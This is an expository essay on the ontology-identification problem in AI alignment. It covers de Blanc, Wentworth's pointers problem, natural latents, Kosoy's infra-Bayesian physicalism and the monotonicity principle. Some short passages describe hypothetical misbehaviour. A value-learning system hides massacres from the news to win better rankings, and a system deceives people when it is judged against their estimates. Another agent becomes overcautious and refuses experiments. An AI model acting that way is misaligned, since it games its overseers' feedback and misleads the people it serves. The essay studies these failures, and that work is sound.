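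A concept can also turn out to cover several things. If people had valued the "heat" of fires and the "heat" of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both once they learned the difference. Stuart Armstrong calls this splintering in his slides *"Generalised" Models*, and gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. A few years later Yugoslavia no longer existed, and the man's loyalties, once compatible, required opposite actions. Armstrong wants to automate the extension of moral categories to such cases, but this example is hard for any automatic method because the man had never had to rank his loyalties in his earlier choices.

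### From one agent to another

An agent meant to act on someone else's values faces the same translation problem, except that the old concepts belong to one agent and the new ones to another. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) imagined an ideal human who maximizes expected utility using a causal model. Most of what she values consists of latent variables, which she infers rather than observes. For example, she sees a smile but cares about the happiness she infers from it. An AI system meant to help her can use her model, which may predict badly, or its own better model, in which her latent variables may not exist. If she wants ghosts to be happy and the system works out that there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the system should do.

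Asking her doesn't get around the problem. Suppose the system shows her pictures from different possible worlds and has her rank them. She ranks a world low if she sees mass graves in a news photograph, but she can't mark down a massacre that nobody photographed, so the system may learn to keep massacres out of the news. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she may not be able to predict their effects or even understand the actions. Someone who lived before modern biology could hardly rank plans for genetic engineering. Watching what she does doesn't solve the problem either, because she may care about people her choices will never affect.

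A reviewer of Wentworth's essay noted how similar this is to de Blanc's problem. We could try to use de Blanc's φ here to map the system's states to the human's. But while a single agent can compare its old model with its new one, the system can't inspect the human's model directly. She does still have her old concepts, though, and can object to a translation.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, agreed about the difficulty but doubted that translation is quite the right goal. His example is depression. People speak of it as one hidden condition that causes the symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people could think of it only in the first way, and an AI system only in the second. Demski didn't want the system to simply convince people that depression has been cured, fall back on their poorer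 model, or settle for the best available translation when no translation is good.

He proposed starting from the perspective of the people who want help. They may have good reason to think that the system judges depression better than they do, just as someone might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for research on depression more than she trusts herself. The system should then act on models that, in people's own judgment, track the things they care about. Its estimate should track the truth, because if it only had to match people's estimates, it could succeed by deceiving them.

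This works well for depression, where people can recognize expertise without understanding the details. It works less well for ghosts, since nobody can be an expert on how happy they are. Demski argued that if a person's beliefs and values already determine how she would react to learning that there are no ghosts, the system can work out that reaction and act on it. But suppose she has always explained honesty and the wrongness of murder by what her ancestors' ghosts want, and she doesn't trust herself to react well. She might keep her values and drop the explanation, drop every value she had explained that way, or try to work out which ones she would have come to hold anyway. Demski thinks she needs philosophical help to decide, and he sees this as the core of the problem. One commenter was less worried, because most of what moves people to protect their families doesn't depend on ghosts.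 That may be true of most people, but it doesn't help the few whose values do depend on ghosts.

### Whose beliefs, whose values?

A helper would ideally combine the human's values with its own better beliefs. This requires separating her values from her beliefs, but in Jeffrey's theory her preferences usually don't determine either. For example, two descriptions with different probabilities fitted the gardener's preferences equally well. In the first, a bumper crop was worth 1 and a blight −1, and in the second they were worth 2/3 and −2. An ordinary season was worth 0 in both.

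Suppose an AI system discovers a fertilizer that she has never heard of. If it uses the fertilizer, the probability of a bumper crop is 0.5, of a blight 0.3 and of an ordinary season 0.2. If it doesn't, the season will certainly be ordinary. Under the first description of her values, the fertilizer is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.2, so the system should use it. Under the second, it is worth 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.3 × (−2) ≈ −0.27, so the system should not. Both descriptions give her the same preferences among the propositions she could consider, so the system can't tell which is right by studying those preferences. It would need another way to find out how likely she thinks a blight is, such as asking her.

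Demski mentions two related difficulties. Savage's theorem needs more rankings than we can get by watching a person's actual choices. Armstrong showed that even favoring simple explanations doesn't settle what someone values, since a theory with all the values reversed can be just as simple.

### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when an agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a counterpart of its own concept. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as the gas at either end of a room. Each explains the connection between the parts by a latent variable, meaning that the parts are independent given its value. Alice might use temperature, and Bob might use something she has never thought of.

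Alice's variable is a natural latent if it is also redundant, meaning that one could work out its value from either part alone. Temperature is roughly redundant in a gas that has settled down, because a thermometer gives the same reading at both ends of the room. The main theorem is that Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses to explain the connection, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

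One half of the proof is intuitive. Bob's variable must include whatever the two ends of the room have in common, because otherwise the ends would still be correlated once its value was known. Either end reveals the temperature, so Bob's variable must reveal it too. For the other half, Bob can choose the complete state of the gas at one end as his variable, since knowing it leaves nothing more to explain about that end. For this variable to determine Alice's, it must be possible to work hers out from that end alone, and the same goes for the other end.

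If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Once Carol knows the second batch, her average uncertainty about the majority in the first is only 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias must then determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

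For utility functions, this gives a condition that guarantees something like de Blanc's φ exists. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, each of its values corresponds to a set of values of Bob's variable, so Bob has a proposition for "the room is hot" even if he has never used the word "hot". If he wants to preserve the utility of 8 that Alice assigns to a hot room, he still has to decide how to divide it among the states in his model in which the room is hot.

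The theorem is about information, so it doesn't depend on what an agent thinks a variable is made of. If a caloric theorist's measure of caloric rises and falls exactly with temperature, it is just as natural as temperature, and Bob can translate "rich in caloric" as "hot". Yudkowsky would probably approve of this translation. But a theorist who valued the fluid itself would say that Bob had replaced what she values with something else, and the theorem doesn't show that she is wrong.

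It also takes the agents' probabilities as given. In Demski's example of the traveller, two descriptions fit the same preferences but differ on whether her path and the world she is in are independent. A natural latent has to make the two parts of the world independent, so the same variable could be natural on one description of an agent and not on another. Someone who knew only the agent's preferences might be unable to tell whether the guarantee applied.

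Many variables are not natural latents. If Carol tosses her coin only twice, the results are correlated, because heads on the first toss is evidence of a bias towards heads. But neither toss alone reveals the bias, and no other variable meets both conditions exactly. Bob could explain the correlation by using the result of the first toss as his latent variable, and the bias would not be a function of that result. So if Alice wants the coin to be fair, she cares about something that Bob's model may not contain, even though they agree on every prediction about the tosses.

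## What would a complete solution need, and can it keep utility functions?

In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agreed with Demski that the ontology problem is real, and found it odd that an agent should have to change the domain of its utility function whenever it learns better physics. But she thought that Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. In her view, a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and explain how observations change their desirabilities. It would also need proofs that the resulting framework has properties that give it prescriptive power. She also claimed that one can solve the problem without Jeffrey's theory and keep utility functions.

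### What the axioms supply

Bolker's axioms describe an algebra's structure but don't provide a language. A complete atomless algebra is uncountable, and a language with a finite alphabet has only countably many finite sentences, so an agent that thinks in sentences can express only part of the algebra. As the example of the coloured pointer showed, you can't tell from an algebra's structure which concepts the agent has, so meeting Kosoy's demand for a language requires something from outside the axioms. Logical induction supplies a formal language, though somebody still has to define diamonds in it.

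Conditioning partly meets the demand for an updating rule. When the agent learns E, the desirability of A becomes U(A and E), so an agent that could already consider E needs no further rule. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes conditioning as rigid, because learning E raises the probability of E to 1 and leaves all probabilities conditional on E unchanged. Yablo argues that rigid updating is sometimes wrong, because when we learn that E is true, we may change our minds about what makes it true.

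Suppose the gardener learns that something has damaged her seedlings. Frost damage has a desirability of 1 for her and slug damage 4, and she had thought them equally likely given damage, so damage had a desirability of 2.5. If the way she learns of the damage leaves her 90 per cent sure that frost caused it, the desirability falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Jeffrey's probability kinematics can represent this if she shifts the probabilities of frost damage and slug damage separately. But neither rule covers an observation she had no proposition for, so together they meet only part of Kosoy's demand.

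The axioms help least with the third demand. Bolker's theorems characterize agents with coherent preferences, but don't show that such agents do well. Kosoy comes from learning theory, where the usual guarantee is a regret bound, a limit on how much an agent loses by not knowing from the start what kind of environment it is in. Suppose a gardener has a hundred seasons and two fertilizers, one that yields 10 a season and one that yields 4. If she tries each once and then sticks with the better one, she loses only 6. If she is almost certain, wrongly, that the better one would kill her plants, she never tries it and loses 600, yet she may satisfy all of Bolker's axioms throughout. The lack of a regret bound is a fair complaint, but it applies equally to Savage's theorem.

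### Utility in everyday terms

Kosoy explained in a 2020 comment how an agent could keep a utility function without defining it on microscopic physics. The function can instead depend on the world as described in the ontology the agent's values use, an ontology she called macroscopic. The agent's beliefs then include finer physics as a model of how the things in that ontology behave.

Soares's diamond-making system would do better with this approach. Its utility would be the number of tonnes of diamond, with "diamond" as a basic term. Nuclear physics would then be a hypothesis that predicts how many tonnes each plan will yield. Plan A, which yields a million tonnes if nuclear physics is true, scores 999,000, while plan B, which yields one gram if the contrived theory is true, scores almost nothing.

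But the nuclear hypothesis can make these predictions only if it includes a rule for how much diamond there is in any arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons. The system can test some parts of this rule, for example by checking whether the things it classes as diamond scratch glass, but it can't test others. Two rules that differ only on whether carbon-14 diamond counts may predict the same observations, in which case the system's initial probabilities for the two rules determine how it treats carbon-14 diamond.

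Another commenter thought the domain of a utility function could be tiny. For the agent with the button, it could contain only "pressed" and "not pressed". The agent would give "pressed" a probability close to 1 if it pressed the button now, and only its beliefs would cover the rest of the world. The utility function would not need revision when the agent learned new facts. The commenter granted that working out the probabilities was hard, but noted that Jeffrey's agent has to do this too.

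Demski answered that an agent organizes its ontology around what it can perceive, and that two outcomes are too few to represent the only thing this agent can perceive, which is whether someone presses the button on a particular day. The commenter replied that the domain of the utility function need not be the agent's whole ontology, just as Savage has separate sets of states and consequences. Demski thought this reply gave up the view he had been attacking, on which utility is a function of the same worlds the agent has beliefs about, and that the commenter was now reasoning much as Jeffrey does. He also found Savage's separation strange, because Savage's agent can't have beliefs about which things are matters of belief and which are matters of preference.

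Demski seems right that the two proposals are close. If pressing is worth 10 and never pressing −10, the commenter's agent can evaluate any proposition A by the formula

U(A) = 10 × P(pressed | A) − 10 × P(not pressed | A).

This obeys the desirability rule, so the agent is one of Jeffrey's agents, and its values depend on a single question. But the commenter was also right that such an agent has a utility function, which is very simple. The difficulty is now in the probability of "pressed", which can be uncomputable, as Kosoy's example of the random program showed.

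### Do human values fit one ontology?

Demski saw Kosoy's proposal as another way to avoid making utility a function of microscopic physics, and he didn't want to argue strongly against it. For the sake of discussion, he suggested that people may not attach their values to one fixed everyday ontology, but switch between several. Perhaps only a model of how people reason, something like a trader in a logical induction market, could capture how they switch.

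Kosoy thought it was clear enough what she attaches utility to. If she cares about people, her utility function includes a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary. Demski said such a model wouldn't be easy to write down. Kosoy agreed, and said she had meant only that it exists.

He then asked about beauty. Someone may want beautiful things to exist even if nobody sees them, and it is hard to say what kind of object this value is about. Kosoy found the example ill-defined. She could imagine valuing wild nature, with "wild nature" as a basic term, or wanting certain computations to produce outputs with some mathematical property that we might call beauty. Beyond that, she didn't understand the preference, and she asked for an example as simple as the diamond maximizer. Her request was reasonable, but people can have a value before they can say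 exactly what it is about.

Demski's other example was combining the values of an economist and a hippie. In the economist's ontology, only individuals have utility, each values only their own pleasure, and adding different people's utilities requires an exchange rate, which the market sets implicitly. In the hippie's ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and two people can be on the same wavelength. Kosoy had said that one can always average several hypotheses into one. Demski replied that averaging was the wrong operation here, because the two ontologies mostly describe different things. Combining them takes philosophical work, and he saw no reason to assume that this work ever ends with a function of some fixed set of entities.

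Kosoy asked why anyone would want to combine them. Her theory describes the preferences that an ideal agent can have, and she distinguished these from people's preferences, which are only partly coherent. She would model people's preferences as changing over time and leave an AI system to learn how they change. This approach is sensible, but people change their preferences both when they think something through and when an advertisement influences them. A system that is supposed to help people needs to know which of these changes to respect, even if it can predict both.

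Demski also worried that Kosoy's agent would be too cautious. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about whatever its everyday ontology leaves open, meaning that it uses a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. It judges each act by the worst expected result that any of them gives. Demski feared that an agent that knew only everyday physics would refuse to run experiments under unusual conditions, in case an experiment destroyed the world.

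Suppose an experiment is worth 5 if it is harmless and −1000 if it destroys the world, and doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that considers the worst case over every possibility about the microscopic world does nothing, because the experiment's worst case is −1000. Kosoy replied that her agent assigns ordinary probabilities to more detailed hypotheses, which she calls refinements, and considers the worst case only within each of them. If the experiment is harmless in refinements with a total probability of 0.9999 and destroys the world in the rest, it is worth 0.9999 × 5 − 0.0001 × 1000 ≈ 4.9, and the agent runs it. Demski accepted this answer.

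### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gave up the rule that translates physics into everyday terms, because such rules make some absurd hypotheses simple to state. For example, a robot might describe the world by what its camera shows. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. The robot can easily add to its physics the clause "and when every pixel is black, the electromagnetic force changes strength", because "every pixel is black" is a simple statement in its language. If the robot favours simple hypotheses, it will take this one seriously. A physicist would find it absurd, since a description of that camera and that towel in terms of particles would be enormously long. A rule that translates physics into paperclips has the same defect. Once a hypothesis has a simple term for paperclips, adding that the laws of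 nature change when all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex.

Kosoy and Appel assigned utility to computations instead. Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of distributions because an agent smaller than its world can't have a complete and correct hypothesis about it. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent that sees one bit a day and can understand the pattern only on even days. If the agent wrongly treats the odd-day bits as fair coin tosses, it may fail to learn the even-day pattern. It can still learn that pattern if it allows every distribution for the odd days.

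The method replaces ordinary expectations with worst-case values, which don't add up in the same way. Suppose an agent knows nothing about tomorrow's bit, and one ticket pays 1 if the bit is 0 while another pays 1 if it is 1. Each ticket is worth 0 in the worst case, but the two together are certain to pay 1. Unlike Jeffrey, Kosoy starts from a utility function and gives up the single probability distribution.

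A hypothesis in the theory is a set of joint distributions over possible physical histories and possible assignments of an output to every program the agent considers. Each hypothesis can describe the histories in its own terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields. The agent considers many assignments because it doesn't know all the programs' outputs. Since the distributions are joint, a hypothesis can express, for example, that the number on a calculator's screen will match the output of a certain program.

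From such a hypothesis, an operation called the bridge transform works out which programs the universe runs. A universe runs a program if it would look different depending on the program's output. Suppose a computer in a locked room may be simulating someone at a pleasant dinner, who is asked for a yes or no to more cake at the end. The agent doesn't know the answer. It has a hypothesis about a lamp outside the room:

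| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is no | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shared by both rows | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two rows share a total probability of 0.3, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that need not depend on the program. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the probability that the program is not running is at most this shared probability, so the program runs with probability at least 0.7. If the agent assigns a value of 10 to the program running and 0 to it not running, the worst-case value of the situation is 7. The worst-case value would be 10 if the lamp revealed the answer perfectly, and 0 if the lamp did the same thing whatever the answer.

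The agent finds itself in the universe by the same method. It knows its own source code, and asks whether the universe would look different depending on what that code does when it sees, for example, a red room. If so, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent is therefore an ordinary part of the world its hypotheses describe, and needs no separate rule to connect physics to its senses. This is a direct attempt to answer the self-description question.

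To make a diamond maximizer, a designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition and writes a program that simulates that physics. The agent then wants the universe to run the parts of the simulation that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel had not worked out how to handle a theory that involves chance.

A simulation of diamond is then worth as much as diamond, if it runs the same computation. Filan asked whether such an agent could want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy said it couldn't, because it cares only about which computations run, not what runs them. She thought one could find this either objectionable or liberating.

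### The monotonicity principle

The lamp example gives a lower limit for the probability that the program runs, but no upper limit. Kosoy and Appel say the same is true of every hypothesis in their theory. However thoroughly an agent has described the universe, a finer description might reveal more programs running. Kosoy told Filan that there could be something below the level of quantum fields that encodes a great many suffering people.

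Suppose the person in the locked room is in pain, and the agent assigns a value of −10 to the program running and 0 to it not running. In the worst case the program certainly runs, so the situation is worth −10. If the agent smashed the computer, the lamp would stay dark whatever the program's output. But the program might still be running somewhere that the hypothesis doesn't describe, so the worst case would still be −10, and the agent would not give up anything to smash the computer.

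Such an agent can never act on a preference for some program not to run. The monotonicity principle therefore requires that utility never fall when more programs run. For example, if an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best, however much it dislikes red. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst outcome and must never object to extra copies of itself. An unselfish agent must regard the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and can never consider a world worse than nothing.

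People clearly have preferences that break this rule. Kosoy called it a "huge caveat", and in her review of Demski she named it as the main reservation about her own solution. She and Appel listed several responses:

- People may not be perfect physicalists, and may need a theory of their own.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death may be a hope for something after it.
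- We could accept the principle and its odd consequences.

About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but that the theory remained her best guess.

David Matolcsi argued in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that the trouble has a deeper cause than physicalism. He assumed that the badness of suffering grows more slowly than the number of exact copies of the sufferer, which many people find plausible and which Kosoy's theory requires in an extreme form. If the badness is the square root of the number of copies, the first copy adds 1. But an agent that prepares for the worst must allow for a trillion hidden copies inside the quarks, and one more then adds only about half a millionth. Good things lose no value this way, because in the worst case they have no hidden copies. The agent would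 therefore create a person and have him tortured for a hundred years to get a child an ice cream.

Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent refines them. She conjectured that this good behaviour matters for learning, but said nobody knew whether it was necessary. Her reply limits Matolcsi's objection to agents with that assumption, but these include physicalist agents as she and Appel had defined them.

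### A version without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a new bridge transform, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics. The old transform, now called liberal, keeps every possibility about which programs run, as long as it is consistent with the hypothesis. The new transform, called conservative, starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running, so a hypothesis can now imply that a program is not running. In the locked room, the painful program runs with a probability of 0.7 and the situation has a value of −7. Smashing the computer raises the value to 0, so the agent would give up as much as 7 to do it.

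Kosoy and Appel considered a similar idea in 2021. They rejected it as too easy a way out that would spoil the good behaviour of hypotheses under refinement, and they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. A footnote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* confirms that the new version loses some of this good behaviour. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and a hypothesis allows only one physical state. An agent that doesn't know the output concludes that the program is definitely not running, since nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to cases where the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, because on this theory nothing can settle a program's output without computing it. Under the liberal transform, the agent that didn't know the output would have left open whether the program was running. So the new version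 lets an agent object to suffering, but it also lets the agent be certain of something it must retract when it knows more. How much this matters depends on a theory of learning that doesn't exist yet.

The missing theory of learning also bears on Kosoy's demands. Her theory specifies a language, that of programs, and accounts for how observations affect choice by having the agent choose in advance a policy for everything it might observe. But when Filan asked what loss bounds she and Appel had proved for their agents, she said none. She expected simple ones to hold, such as that an agent able to find out which universe it is in without incurring any loss should do as well as if it had known from the start. The 2025 post still names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest hole. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning that requires the agent to learn only computable mathematics,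 not physics in general, because a single wrong experiment may do irreversible harm. Her theory has come closer than Jeffrey's to meeting her demands, but neither yet has the guarantees she asked for.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics, which caused the ontological crisis de Blanc originally described, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

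### Does a fixed domain answer the transfer question?

Every physicalist agent assigns utility to which programs run and what they output, so a change of physics never leaves it with outcomes it can't score. Kosoy told a commenter that the theory solves ontology identification by asserting that this is the correct ontology. De Blanc rejected a similar solution, in which an agent values only its own inputs. Both solutions fix the domain of the utility function in advance, so nothing needs translating. But computations are a much better domain, since they let an agent care about people and diamonds it never observes.

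The fixed domain can handle some changes of theory. Suppose the caloric theorist values a certain flow of caloric through an iron bar and writes a program that computes it. The same equation describes the flow whether heat is a fluid or a motion of particles, so a universe made of moving particles may run her program, in which case her value survives the new physics without her revising it. Other changes are harder to handle. In caloric theory the total amount of caloric never changes, but in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon gave off heat for as long as the boring went on. A program that conserves caloric gets the cannon wrong, so the universe doesn't run it there. She could write a looser program, but she would have to decide how loose, since a universe of programs doesn't determine how loose it should be.

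Somebody has to make the same sort of decision about diamond. Kosoy and Appel say that diamond could be defined by its everyday physical and chemical properties or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. These definitions may agree in our universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice. A program that tracks only bonds will count carbon-14 diamond as diamond, but one that gives every carbon nucleus the mass of carbon-12 may not. The programmer makes this choice when she writes the program, possibly before she knows about neutrons, so under this theory the programmer, not the agent, has to answer the transfer question. An agent that starts with a large enough algebra has the same difficulty.

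In Wentworth's example, a human wants ghosts to be happy, and her helper has worked out that there are no ghosts. On this view, if the helper is a physicalist and can write a program that simulates a happy ghost, running the program is as good as a happy ghost existing. The helper can therefore give her what she wants by simulating ghosts. This result is strange, and it may not satisfy her if she wanted a particular ghost, such as her grandmother's, to be happy.
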